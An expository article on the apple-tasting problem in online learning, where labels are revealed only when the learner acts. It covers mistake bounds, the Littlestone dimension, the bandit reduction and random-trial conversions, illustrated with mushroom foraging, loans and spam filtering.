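# Apple tasting: learning when only risky actions give feedback

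## Online learning and its two kinds of error

Apple tasting is a problem in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from limited evidence. Items arrive one at a time, and the learner must either act on each one or refuse it. It finds out whether an item was good or bad only if it acts. The name comes from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) and refers to a sorter who can tell a rotten apple from a sound one only by biting into it. The problem belongs to *online learning*, the part of learning theory in which the learner has no training period and must learn while making decisions.

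A forager who finds an unfamiliar mushroom faces the same problem at higher stakes. The forager can inspect the cap, gills and smell, and must then eat the mushroom or leave it. Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, in *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, describe 39 suspected cases of poisoning by amatoxins, which destroy the liver, among people who ate wild mushrooms in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. Three patients needed liver transplants and four died. Many of the 39 had gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, so they were following a rule that had presumably worked for them until then.

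### Items, responses and labels

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, laid down the protocol that most later work follows. Each round has three steps:

1. An item appears, in the form of a description (pale cap, narrow gills, no smell).
2. The learner gives one of two responses, 1 or 0. For the forager, 1 means act (eat it) and 0 means refuse.
3. The learner hears whether the response was right, and so learns the item's true label: 1 for good, 0 for bad.

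The game runs for T rounds, where T is called the *horizon*. In Littlestone's version, the third step happens in every round, whatever the learner did in the second, which is called *full information*. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning*, illustrates this with someone who buys a papaya every day, guesses whether it will be tasty, and then eats it whatever the guess was. A forager would have full information only if a mycologist came along and identified each mushroom after the decision, including the ones left on the ground. We assume for now that the forager has this companion.

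If labels can be arbitrary, past labels don't help the learner predict future ones, and every prediction can be wrong. The theory therefore gives the learner a *hypothesis class*, a set of labelling rules that it considers possible. In the *realizable* setting, one rule in the class labels every item correctly, but the learner does not know which. The rules that agree with every label seen so far form the *version space*, which always contains the correct rule.

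The theory makes no assumptions about the items. An imaginary *adversary* picks them, in whatever order is worst for the learner, so a guarantee that holds against the adversary holds for every sequence of items. A *mistake bound* is such a guarantee: a number M such that the learner makes at most M mistakes, whichever rule is true and whatever items come.

A mistake bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur, and Shalev-Shwartz points out that it also doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever identify the true rule. If the learner sees the same item every day, it soon stops making errors, even though many rules remain in the version space. Something similar may have happened to the foragers in California. A rule can fit every label in one country because no mushroom there distinguishes it from competing rules, then fail elsewhere on the first mushroom that does.

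### Eight rules and a majority vote

Suppose, for illustration, that edibility depends on how dark a mushroom's cap is, on a scale of shades from 1 (palest) to 7 (darkest). The forager knows that the good mushrooms are the darker ones, but not how dark a cap must be. There are eight candidate rules. Each of rules 1 to 7 accepts the shade with its own number and everything darker, so rule 1 accepts every mushroom and rule 7 accepts only the darkest. Rule 8 accepts none.

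One way to play is to pick any surviving rule and follow it until it fails. A forager who starts with rule 1 may eat a bad mushroom of shade 1, switch to rule 2, eat a bad mushroom of shade 2, and so on, making seven errors in all. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) gives the general bound on errors for this method, which is one less than the number of rules.

A majority vote does much better. In each round the learner polls every rule in the version space, does what most of them recommend, and then deletes the rules that the label contradicts. Littlestone calls this the halving algorithm. Here is its worst case with the eight rules, if the learner acts whenever the vote is tied:

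| Round | Shade | Rules voting "good" | Rules voting "bad" | Learner | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | acts | bad | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | acts | bad | 7, 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | acts | bad | 8 |

The learner makes at most three errors, whatever the sequence of mushrooms. Whenever it is wrong, every rule that voted with it is wrong too, and those rules make up at least half of the survivors. So the first error leaves at most four rules, the second at most two and the third at most one. The true rule always survives, so a fourth error is impossible. For a class of |H| rules, the same argument gives at most log₂|H| errors, so at most nine for a thousand rules and nineteen for a million.

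Littlestone adds that the bound still holds if the learner changes its list only after errors and ignores the labels of the rounds it got right. The proof therefore depends only on the labels that follow errors.

### What the total hides

All three errors in the table are *harmful trials* (false positives in the literature), in which the learner acted on a bad item. The opposite error is a *missed good item* (a false negative), in which the learner refuses an item it should have accepted.

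If the learner instead refuses when the vote is tied, the adversary shows shades 4, 2 and 1, all of them good. The learner refuses all three, and the version space shrinks from eight rules to four, then two, then one. The learner again makes three errors, and the same proof covers both runs. But the first forager has eaten three poisonous mushrooms, while the second has passed up three good ones. Brandecker and colleagues put the death rate from amatoxin poisoning at 10% to 20% even with medical treatment. If the three bad mushrooms contained amatoxins and each poisoning carried that risk independently, the first forager's chance of dying would be between 27% and 49%. The mistake bound also assumes that the learner can continue to the next round after an error, but four of the patients in California died.

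The usual measure of loss counts each error of either kind as one point. That is reasonable for guessing whether it will rain, but it is a poor fit when one kind of error does much more harm, such as liver damage rather than a missed meal. A learner with a low total may have made only the more harmful kind. Long and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds separately from the start.

### The Littlestone dimension

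The logarithm of the number of rules is only an upper bound on the number of errors. Suppose there are eight species of mushroom, exactly one of them good, and eight rules that each pick a different species as the good one. The bound is still three errors. But when the first mushroom appears, seven of the eight rules vote to refuse it, and if refusing is an error, that mushroom's species must be the good one. Littlestone uses a class of this kind to show how loose the bound can be, because the majority vote errs at most once, however many rules there are.

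A sharper measure comes from looking at the game from the adversary's side. Keep only rules 1 to 4 from the shade example. The adversary can draw up its plan as a tree, where each label decides which item comes next:

```
                shade 2
           bad /       \ good
          shade 3     shade 1
       bad /  \ good  bad /  \ good
     rule 4  rule 3  rule 2  rule 1
```

Whichever labels the adversary chooses, some rule agrees with all of them. For example, if shade 2 is bad and shade 3 is good, rule 3 fits. A class *shatters* a tree when every route through the tree has a rule that matches it. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that it shatters, counted in items along a route. These four rules have dimension 2. All eight rules have dimension 3, and the tree they shatter has shade 4 at the top, shades 2 and 6 below it, and shades 1, 3,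 5 and 7 below those. The class with one good species has dimension 1, because only one rule agrees with the label "good", so the adversary has no choices left after giving it.

Littlestone proved that this number is the best mistake bound any deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) can achieve. The tree gives half of the proof, that no such learner can do better. The adversary starts at the top, waits for the learner's response, declares it wrong and moves down the matching branch. It can do this once per level, and at the bottom there is still a rule consistent with all of its answers.

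Littlestone proved the other half with a learner that never does worse, the *standard optimal algorithm*. It works like the majority vote, except that it sides with the camp of larger Littlestone dimension instead of the camp with more members. Each error then lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. Suppose instead that an error left the dimension unchanged at d. The camp that was right would have dimension d, and so would the camp the learner sided with, since its dimension is at least as large. Joining a shattered tree of depth d from each camp under the current item would then give a shattered tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible in a version space of dimension d.

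Some simple-looking classes have infinite dimension. If the shade of a cap can be any real number between 0 and 1 and the cut-off can fall anywhere, the adversary can keep showing the midpoint between the darkest bad cap and the palest good one so far, and the learner can be wrong in every round. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz show in *Agnostic Online Learning* that even if the learner randomizes its predictions, the adversary can still force an expected number of errors of at least half the dimension. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) much later gave the exact figure for randomized learners, which is the depth of a suitably averaged version of the same tree.

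### When no rule is perfect

All of this assumes that the true rule is in the class, which is a strong assumption for mushrooms. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a standard data set of 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species, takes its descriptions from a field guide that states that no simple rule determines edibility. In the *agnostic* setting, the learner drops the assumption, and every rule in the class may be wrong about some items. The majority vote as described then fails, because it would delete even the best rule after its first mistake.

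No finite mistake bound is possible here, so researchers instead measure *regret*, which is the learner's errors minus those of the best single rule in hindsight. A learner that errs 30 times when the best rule would have erred 22 times has a regret of 8. One standard method lowers a rule's weight each time the rule errs, rather than deleting it as the majority vote would, and then picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. Shalev-Shwartz shows that this method's expected regret over T rounds is at most √(½ T ln|H|), or about 102 for eight rules and 10,000 rounds. Ben-David and colleagues found that, for classes of any size, the best achievable regret grows like the square root of the product of T and the Littlestone dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

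The randomness is necessary, and the adversary must fix each label before it sees the learner's response. Without both conditions, regret can grow linearly in the number of rounds, T, even with only two rules. If one rule labels everything good and the other labels everything bad, an adversary that can predict or see the learner's response can contradict it in every round. The learner then makes T errors while one of the rules makes at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2.

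A learner with low regret can still make harmful mistakes. Regret measures how much worse the learner does than the best available rule, so if following that rule means being poisoned once a month, a learner with no regret may be poisoned just as often.

### Taking the label away

If the forager has the same eight rules, one of them true, but no mycologist, the only way to learn a mushroom's label is to eat it. This is the feedback of apple tasting. How much of the majority-vote argument still holds?

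Most of the halving argument still holds when only risky actions give feedback. The forager still sides with at least half of the surviving rules, and it never deletes the true rule. When it tries a harmful mushroom, it learns that the vote was wrong and deletes every rule that called the mushroom good. It gets no label after correctly refusing a mushroom, but as Littlestone remarked, the proof doesn't need one. The argument fails when the forager refuses a good mushroom. At least half of the surviving rules were wrong, but without a label the forager can't tell, so it deletes none of them.

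Without the mycologist, the bound can fail even if every mushroom has the same shade. Suppose rule 1 is true, so that every mushroom is good, and the first one has shade 3. Rules 1, 2 and 3 vote to eat it and the other five vote against, so the forager leaves it and all eight rules stay on the list. The next mushroom also has shade 3, and the vote is the same. After a thousand such mushrooms, the forager has made a thousand errors, all of them good mushrooms left uneaten. With the mycologist there, the forager could have made at most three errors in a lifetime.

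## The apple-tasting model and where the danger lies

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, were the first to study a learner in the forager's position once the mycologist has gone. They kept Littlestone's three steps but changed the last one:

1. The adversary picks an item and its label, and shows the learner only the item.
2. The learner acts or refuses.
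3. The learner loses a point if it acted on a bad item or refused a good one. If it acted, it sees the label. If it refused, it sees nothing.

The ten-page conference paper became a 55-page journal article by Long and colleagues, and later authors usually cite the longer version. The problem is also called "one-sided feedback", as in Bechavod and Roth's *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022). *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) treats lending and hiring decisions of this kind under the name "selective labels".

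A wrong refusal costs the learner a point even though it never finds out. Here are five rounds with the eight shade rules, where rule 4 is true, so that shades 4 and up are good:

| Round | Shade | True label | Learner | Learner sees | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | good | acts | good | none |
| 2 | 3 | bad | acts | bad | harmful trial |
| 3 | 4 | good | refuses | nothing | missed good item |
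| 4 | 2 | bad | refuses | nothing | none |
| 5 | 5 | good | refuses | nothing | missed good item |

The learner has made three errors but knows of only one. The two labels it has seen leave rules 4, 5 and 6 in the version space. If rule 6 were true, the refusals in rounds 3 and 5 would both have been correct, and if rule 5 were true, one of them would have been. So the learner can work out that it has made between one and three errors, but not exactly how many. It always knows how many harmful trials it has had. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) uses a star in the learner's record wherever a refusal left the label unknown, and the learner's later choices can depend only on that record.

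As before, the learner aims for few errors in the realizable setting and low regret in the agnostic one. In *Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2024) count a class as learnable if some learner's expected errors (or regret) grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This is weaker than requiring a fixed mistake bound. A learner that makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million would meet the weaker requirement if the pattern continued.

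### Two stories about apples

Papers differ on what the apples are for. In one version, the learner wants to eat them, and the harm is in tasting a rotten one. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) describes a learner that tries to eat the good apples and avoid the bad ones, so its errors are the good apples it passes up and the bad ones it eats. Raman and colleagues describe the task the same way.

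In the other story, the learner works for an orchard. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011), the orchard either tastes each apple or puts it up for sale. A tasted apple can't be sold, so tasting a healthy one wastes it, but the serious mistake is to sell a rotten one. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) uses this version too, as does *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), which sets it in a packing plant. Grant and Leslie trace the story to the original papers, although Helmbold, who co-wrote those papers, was telling the eater's version by 1997. The orchard story is more realistic about apples. *Making the Grade*, in the US Department of Agriculture's AgResearch Magazine, reports that good-looking apples don't always taste good and that the usual grading tests destroy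 the apples tested.

With one point for each error, the losses are:

| | Sound apple | Rotten apple |
|---|---|---|
| Eater tastes it (and sees the label) | 0 | 1 |
| Eater leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| Orchard tastes it (and sees the label) | 1 | 0 |
| Orchard sells it | 0 | 1 |

Swapping "sound" and "rotten" in the bottom two rows gives the top two, so the two stories are the same game with different labels. An item is good if acting on it is right. In the orchard, acting means tasting, so the good items are the rotten apples. Any strategy for the eater also works for the orchard once the labels are swapped, and it makes the same number of errors.

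The translation must also swap which label it is right to act on, because swapping the labels alone can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Suppose there is an endless supply of species and exactly one is bad. A forager can eat everything until it hits the bad species, then avoid that species, making only one error. Now suppose exactly one species is good. With a mycologist, the forager would again make at most one error. Without one, Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of errors grows with the horizon, because a forager that skips the good species gets no sign that it has made a mistake.

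### When one error is much worse

The two stories differ once one error is worse than the other. Suppose the worse error carries a penalty of 100 points and the lesser one a penalty of 1. Suppose also that both learners start with the eight shade rules again and taste whenever at least one surviving rule recommends it. Neither learner ever skips an item it should taste, since the true rule always survives. Each mistaken taste eliminates at least one rule, so each learner makes at most seven errors. The orchard loses up to 7 points, for seven healthy apples it could have sold, while the eater loses up to 700, for seven rotten apples or, if the eater is a forager, seven poisonous mushrooms.

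In the orchard, tasting is both cautious and informative, so a worker who is unsure about an apple should taste it. A cautious forager instead leaves an uncertain mushroom alone and learns nothing. A forager so cautious that it eats only mushrooms that all surviving rules classify as safe will never eat, because rule 8 classifies every mushroom as unsafe.

Grant and Leslie's loss table covers both situations. Acting on a bad item costs 1 and refusing one costs nothing. Acting on a good item costs *a*, since even a justified investigation takes work, and refusing one costs *r*, which is at least as large as *a*. If the learner thinks an item is good with probability *p*, it expects to lose *rp* by refusing and (1 − *p*) + *ap* by acting. Ignoring the value of the label, it should act when

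*p* > 1 / (1 + *r* − *a*).

In Grant and Leslie's example of card fraud, acting means investigating a transaction, and the "good" items are the fraudulent ones. If an investigation costs 1 whatever it finds and an undetected fraud costs 50, the bank should investigate any transaction with more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. For a forager who considers a poisoning 50 times as bad as a missed meal, *r* is 1/50, *a* is 0, and the threshold is 98%. The bank therefore gets labels for many doubtful transactions in its normal work, while the forager gets them only for mushrooms that already seemed nearly certain to be safe.

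### Sorting the cases

So for any real problem there are two things to find out: which action reveals the label, and which error does more harm.

| Case | Informative action | Silent action | Worse error | Riskier action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mushrooms | eat | leave | eating a poisonous one | informative |
| Loans | lend | decline | lending to someone who defaults | informative |
| Release from custody | release | detain | depends on whose harm counts | disputed |
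| Spam filtering | deliver to inbox | send to spam folder | losing a genuine message | silent |
| Machine parts | inspect | pass | passing a faulty part | silent |

The entry for loans takes the lender's point of view. A lender that earns 500 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 10,000 on a default needs to be about 95% sure of repayment, so it is nearly in the forager's position. For an applicant who would have repaid, the harmful error is the refusal. Bechavod and Roth warn that ignoring the one-sided feedback in such decisions can create loops that amplify and disguise historical bias. A bank that has never lent to people in some district has no record of repayments or defaults there to show whether its policy is justified.

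In custody decisions, it is harder to say which error is worse. Raman and colleagues mention predictions of reoffending. If a court detains someone because it expects them to commit another crime, nobody finds out whether they would have. A wrong release may leave a victim, while a wrong detention takes away the liberty of someone who would have done no harm. Comparing these harms is a moral and legal question that we can't settle from the feedback. But the feedback does affect which error people notice, since only the wrong releases come to light.

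The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing when applied to spam. Taylor and Fingal (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, an overview of Google's filtering, call a genuine message in the spam box a false positive, because their filter is looking for spam. In apple tasting, the same message is a false negative, because the "positive" response is the one that reveals the label, which here is delivery. Losing a job offer is serious, while an unwanted advertisement in the inbox is only a nuisance, so the risky action is sending a message to the spam box, which gives no feedback. That changes if the unwanted message is a convincing fraud.

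The same employer can face both kinds of problem. Bechavod and Roth treat hiring as the informative action, since a company sees how well someone does the job only if it hires them, and a bad hire may be expensive. Devale and colleagues treat the interview as the informative action. A wasted interview takes only a few hours, so the company can interview doubtful candidates to learn which features of an application matter.

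### Cases that fit badly

Chase and Mehalel write in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that a message in the spam folder is "usually not presented to the user", but some users do look. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of finding and correcting each genuine message that the filter puts there. A filter that takes a majority vote of eight rules can make only three labelled errors, so it makes at most 300 errors on average, however long it runs. Under strict apple tasting, the same filter could keep losing genuine messages forever. In the long run, then, a spam folder that people occasionally check is closer to full information, although a user who has lost only 20 messages probably won't notice the difference.

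This depends on the checks being random. People tend to look in the folder when they are expecting something, so messages they weren't expecting stay lost. Users rarely felt the need to check, which Taylor and Fingal took as a sign that the filter was accurate. This is weak evidence, because someone who never looks can't know what they have missed. Labels from the inbox are also imperfect, because the filter has to treat a message as good if the user doesn't report it, and some users delete spam without reporting it.

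Delayed feedback is another difficulty. In Grant and Leslie's model, the learner sees the label immediately after acting, but a borrower may default years after taking out a loan. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and the first defaults appear after a year, it will have made 12,000 loans under a bad rule before seeing any evidence that the rule is bad. In the majority-vote example, a delay of 100 rounds could turn each of the forager's three poisonings into about a hundred. If the delay is longer than the horizon, the learner gets no feedback even when it acts, so it can only guess.

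The model fits worst when a harmful trial ends the learning, since a dead forager can't use the label. Every label that a living forager has collected by eating is therefore "good", however dangerous the mushrooms are. A forager that has eaten fifty safe meals may have a good rule or may have been lucky. If each meal carried an independent 2% risk of death, about 36% of foragers would survive fifty meals. Apple tasting still makes sense if the learner is a group that shares its records. A village can learn which mushroom killed a forager, though individual members still bear the harm, and a bank can survive one bad loan.

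### Other ways of hiding the label

In *bandit feedback*, the learner finds out how well its chosen action did but not how well the others would have done. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Alon and colleagues give the example of a website that shows each visitor one of several advertisements and records whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. If there are three possible labels and the learner is told only that its guess was wrong, it still doesn't know which of the other two is correct.

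Under bandit feedback, the learner is told only whether its guess was right. With two labels, this amounts to full information, because a forager who refuses a mushroom and hears that this was a mistake knows that the mushroom was good. Apple tasting doesn't simplify in this way, since the forager isn't told whether a refusal was right. Grant and Leslie make a similar comparison with a problem in which the learner names a set of possible labels and sees the true one only if it is in the set. With two labels, that problem also reduces to full information, because seeing nothing identifies the other label, whereas in apple tasting seeing nothing is compatible with both.

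In *active learning*, the learner can get a label without taking the risky action, as when a forager pays a mycologist to identify a mushroom before deciding whether to eat it. Helmbold and Panizza studied a version in which the learner makes a prediction, then chooses whether to ask for the label. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the learner didn't ask. A learner that asks whenever its surviving rules disagree never makes such a mistake, and always needs fewer labels than there are rules. With our eight shade rules, the forager pays for at most seven identifications and is never poisoned.

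The same application can fit either model. In *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, Sculley studied spam filters that can request a label for a message, because trustworthy labels may be hard to obtain. Such a filter doesn't have to deliver a doubtful message to learn whether it is spam, since it can request the label from its user. Grant and Leslie mention another model, in which classifiers may abstain when they are uncertain. In apple tasting, refusing a mushroom counts as a prediction that it is bad rather than as an abstention, and the learner loses a point if the mushroom is good.

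### A bandit with one known arm

One bandit problem does match apple tasting. A gambler can either play a slot machine with unknown odds or keep the money. Keeping the money has a known result, and only playing gives information about how the machine pays.

To turn apple tasting into this problem, take the loss from refusing each kind of item and subtract it from the loss of both actions:

| | Good item | Bad item |
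|---|---|---|
| Act, original loss | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse, original loss | 1 | 0 |
| Act, after subtraction | −1 | 1 |
| Refuse, after subtraction | 0 | 0 |

Refusing now always gives a loss of 0, so it is the arm with a known loss. Acting gains or loses a point, and the learner can infer the label from the result. The learner therefore always sees its own loss in the new game, which is ordinary bandit feedback.

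The subtraction doesn't affect regret, because in each round it lowers the loss of both actions by the same amount. Take ten items, six good and four bad. In the original game, always refusing gives a total loss of 6 and always acting gives 4, a difference of 2. The subtraction removes one point for every good item, whatever the learner does. Always refusing then gives 0 and always acting gives −6 + 4 = −2, so the difference is still 2. In the rounds where the learner refuses, the amount removed is exactly the loss that it couldn't observe.

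Antos and colleagues noticed the match when they plotted the losses of the two games and saw that one plot was the other shifted sideways. Bechavod and Roth use a variant to apply existing bandit algorithms to loans and hiring. They assign a loss of 0 or 1 to acting, as in the original game, and ½ to every refusal. This halves the differences in loss between actions, keeps the actions in the same order, and avoids negative losses.

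The subtraction also works with unequal losses, but treating apple tasting as an ordinary bandit problem can waste information. Grant and Leslie studied items described by *d* numerical features, with labels that depend partly on those features and partly on chance. They proved a regret bound for a method that picks each action with the probability that it is best. That bound grows as √*d*, up to logarithmic factors, while the bound they cite for the general bandit problem grows as *d*. With 100 features, the apple-tasting bound is about ten times smaller.

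## How random trials make up for missing labels, and what they cost

The forager that followed the vote left a thousand good mushrooms of shade 3 uneaten, so it never got a label that could change the vote. If it had eaten each rejected mushroom with probability 1/100, it would have passed up 99 good mushrooms of that shade on average before eating one, finding it good and deleting the five rules that had voted against it. But the same habit would also make it eat bad mushrooms that the vote was right to reject.

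Long and colleagues worked out how often a learner should make random trials. Their method turns any deterministic learner designed for full information into a randomized learner for apple tasting.

### The conversion

Call the full-information learner the *inner learner*. The method needs two guarantees about it. On any sequence of items that some rule in the class labels correctly, it must make at most M₊ harmful trials and miss at most M₋ good items. Each round then goes as follows:

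1. The learner shows the item to the inner learner, which recommends acting or refusing.
2. If the recommendation is to act, the learner acts.
3. If the recommendation is to refuse, the learner acts anyway with probability √(M₋/T), and otherwise refuses.
4. If the learner acted, it passes the item and its label to the inner learner. If it refused, it passes on nothing, and the inner learner continues as if the item had never appeared.

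Step 4 makes the inner learner's guarantees usable. Suppose the forager sees 10,000 mushrooms and eats 300 of them. The inner learner has then played 300 rounds with full information, because it saw the label in each one. The rule that labels all 10,000 mushrooms correctly also labels those 300 correctly. The guarantees cover every sequence that the rule labels correctly, so they cover this one, even though chance partly determined which mushrooms were in it.

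### Counting the errors

Write *p* for the trial probability √(M₋/T). The learner always follows a recommendation to act, so it can go wrong in only three ways:

| Recommendation | Learner | Item | Error | Expected number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act | acts | bad | harmful trial | M₊ |
| refuse | acts at random | bad | harmful trial | T*p* = √(T·M₋) |
| refuse | refuses | good | missed good item | M₋(1/*p* − 1) = √(T·M₋) − M₋ |

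When the learner acts on the inner learner's recommendation and the item is bad, the trial is harmful and the inner learner receives the label. Its recommendations cause at most M₊ such trials.

The inner learner recommends refusing in at most T rounds, and the learner overrides it in a fraction *p* of them. This gives at most *pT* random trials, and at worst the item is bad in every one.

Missed good items are harder to bound because the learner never sees their labels. Whenever the inner learner wrongly recommends refusing a good item, the learner still acts with probability *p*, which exposes the error. On average, 1/*p* − 1 such errors go unexposed before one is exposed. After M₋ of them have been exposed, the inner learner never wrongly recommends refusing again. If it did, that item and the labels it had already seen would form a sequence on which it missed M₋ + 1 good items, which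 its guarantee rules out. So the expected number of missed good items is at most M₋(1/*p* − 1).

Adding the three rows gives M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) − M₋. Raman and colleagues, who set out this proof in full, drop the last term and state the bound as

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

This bound holds on average over the learner's random choices, for any sequence of items the adversary picks. The learner may do better or worse in a single run.

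### One good species among endlessly many

Suppose again that the supply of species is endless and exactly one is good. With a mycologist, the forager makes only one mistake, refusing the good species once, so M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 1.

Suppose the forager no longer has the mycologist and T is 10,000. The trial probability is √(1/10,000), or 1%, so the forager eats one in a hundred of the mushrooms it would otherwise leave. Losing the labels raises the bound on its expected errors from one to 200, made up of about 100 harmful trials and 100 missed good items.

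An adversary can come close to this bound. Suppose it shows 9,500 different bad species and then the good one 500 times. The forager can expect to eat 95 bad mushrooms and pass up about 98 good ones, for a total of about 193 mistakes. The order matters because, if the good species came first, the forager would probably find it within a few hundred rounds and then know that everything else was bad.

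The number of good mushrooms missed also varies much more from run to run than the number of bad ones eaten, because it depends on when the forager first happens to try a good one. In one run in a hundred, the forager eats the good species the first time it sees it, while in about one run in twenty it passes it up at least 300 times. The number of bad mushrooms eaten lies between 76 and 114 in about 95% of runs.

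### Why the probability is √(M₋/T)

A lower trial probability means fewer bad mushrooms eaten, but the good species takes longer to find. These are the limits on the expected errors for one good species and 10,000 rounds:

| Trial probability | Harmful trials | Missed good items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 249 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 2% | 200 | 49 | 249 |
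| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |

The −M₋ term is fixed, so only T*p* and M₋/*p* depend on *p*. Their product is always T·M₋, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting T*p* equal to M₋/*p* gives *p* = √(M₋/T). This choice is best only if both kinds of error count the same. A forager who considers poisoning worse than a missed meal would choose a lower *p* and miss more meals.

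The formula also requires T in advance. If T is unknown, the learner can use the probability √(M₋/*t*) in round *t*, which makes trials frequent at first and rarer later. The expected number of random trials is then at most √M₋ times the sum of 1/√*t* over all rounds, which is at most 2√(T·M₋). The probability never falls below √(M₋/T), so the limit on missed good items still holds. The total is at most M₊ + 3√(T·M₋), or 300 errors instead of 200 in the example.

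### Trials the learner can skip

As described, the conversion makes some pointless trials. A forager that has eaten a species and found it bad will still eat it again one time in a hundred. After finding the good species, it will still eat one in a hundred of the others. If it found the good species in round 1,000 and the remaining 9,000 mushrooms were all bad, it would eat about 90 of them despite already knowing which rule was true.

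In the realizable setting, the learner can avoid this by keeping track of the version space, the set of rules consistent with every label seen so far. If every surviving rule classifies an item as bad, the item is certainly bad and its label would eliminate no rules, so the learner can skip the random trial without missing any more good items. In the limit on harmful trials, T can then be replaced by the number of rounds in which the surviving rules disagree.

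This can prevent many poisonings in an ordinary wood, where the same species keep turning up. It doesn't help with 9,500 species the forager has never eaten, each of which might be the good one. It also depends on the true rule being in the class, since otherwise all the surviving rules could be wrong about the same item.

### Choosing the inner learner

In the bound, M₋ is multiplied by T and M₊ is not, so an inner learner's missed good items raise the bound much more than the bad items it accepts. A learner that makes fewer mistakes with full information can therefore be the worse choice here.

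With the eight shade rules and T = 10,000, a majority vote that eats on a tie eats at most three harmful mushrooms. It misses at most two good ones, because the first wrong refusal leaves at most three rules and the second leaves only one. The conversion's bound is therefore 3 + 2√20,000, or about 286. The learner that eats whenever at least one surviving rule accepts the mushroom has M₊ = 7 and M₋ = 0, so its trial probability is zero and its bound is 7. The majority vote has the better guarantee with a mycologist, three errors against seven, but without one its bound is about 40 times the other learner's.

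The same thing happens with rules that combine yes-or-no features, for which Long and colleagues obtained nearly optimal learners. Suppose a mushroom has 20 such features (a ring on the stem, white gills and so on), and consider two kinds of rule:

- **Any one feature is enough.** A mushroom is good if it has at least one feature from some unknown list. The inner learner starts with all 20 features on its list and recommends eating any mushroom that has one of them. When a mushroom turns out to be bad, it crosses off every feature that the mushroom had. Its list always includes the true one, so it never misses a good mushroom, and each harmful trial removes at least one feature. M₊ is 20 and M₋ is 0.
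- **Every feature is required.** A mushroom is good only if it has all the features on the unknown list. The inner learner again starts with all 20, and recommends eating only mushrooms that have every feature still listed. When a mushroom it rejected turns out to be good, it crosses off the features that the mushroom lacked. It never makes a harmful trial, but it can miss a good mushroom up to 20 times. M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 20.

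With full information, both inner learners make at most 20 errors. Under apple tasting with 10,000 rounds, the bound is still 20 if any one feature is enough, but rises to 2√200,000, or about 894, if every feature is required.

The forager could also avoid random trials in the harder case by eating whenever some surviving rule accepts the mushroom. It would never miss a good one, but it could be poisoned in all 10,000 rounds. There are more than a million possible lists of required features, and an adversary can choose mushrooms that eliminate very few of them at a time. Random trials work much better over this many rounds, though they still lead to hundreds of errors in the worst case.

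### Why a cleverer learner can't avoid the growth

The bound for one good species grows as √T. No learner can avoid growth of this order, even if it plans its trials better than the conversion, which makes them blindly.

The adversary divides the 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100 and shows a single new species throughout each block. It knows the learner's method, including the probabilities, but not how the random choices will turn out. Before the game starts, it calculates for each block the probability that the learner would eat that block's species at least once if every species were bad.

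Suppose this probability is below one half in some block. The adversary makes that block's species the good one, so all the species before it are bad. Until the learner eats the good species, it sees the same labels as if that species were bad, so it behaves the same way. With probability more than one half, it refuses the species all 100 times, so on average it misses more than 50 good items.

Now suppose the probability is at least one half in every block. The adversary makes all 100 species that appear bad, and the good species never appears. The learner has at least an even chance of a harmful trial in each of the 100 blocks, so it makes at least 50 harmful trials on average.

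Either way, the learner makes at least 50 errors on average. For a horizon of T rounds, the same argument with √T blocks of √T rounds gives at least √T/2 errors. Raman and colleagues use blocks in a similar way to prove a lower bound for every hypothesis class, but for this class their general formula gives only √T/8.

The block length balances the two outcomes, much as the trial probability did for the conversion. With blocks of 10 rounds, a learner that tends to refuse could miss as few as 5 good mushrooms on average. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, there would be only ten species, so a learner that tends to eat could make as few as 5 harmful trials on average.

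With the conversion itself, the forager has a 63% chance of eating a given species at least once in 100 showings, so the adversary would make every species bad. The forager can then expect to eat 63 bad mushrooms if it skips species it already knows to be bad, and 100 if it doesn't.

The adversary in this argument fixes the whole sequence beforehand, so it doesn't need to react to the learner's choices. Devale and colleagues found that for classes like this one, errors still grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the learner, rather than the adversary, decides which item to consider next.

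### A lower bound for any class

Long and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to any hypothesis class. It has a condition about full-information learners. Suppose that every deterministic learner with full information can be forced into at least M₊ harmful trials or at least M₋ missed good items. Then every apple-tasting learner, randomized or not, makes an expected number of errors of at least

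½ · min{½√(T·M₋), M₊}

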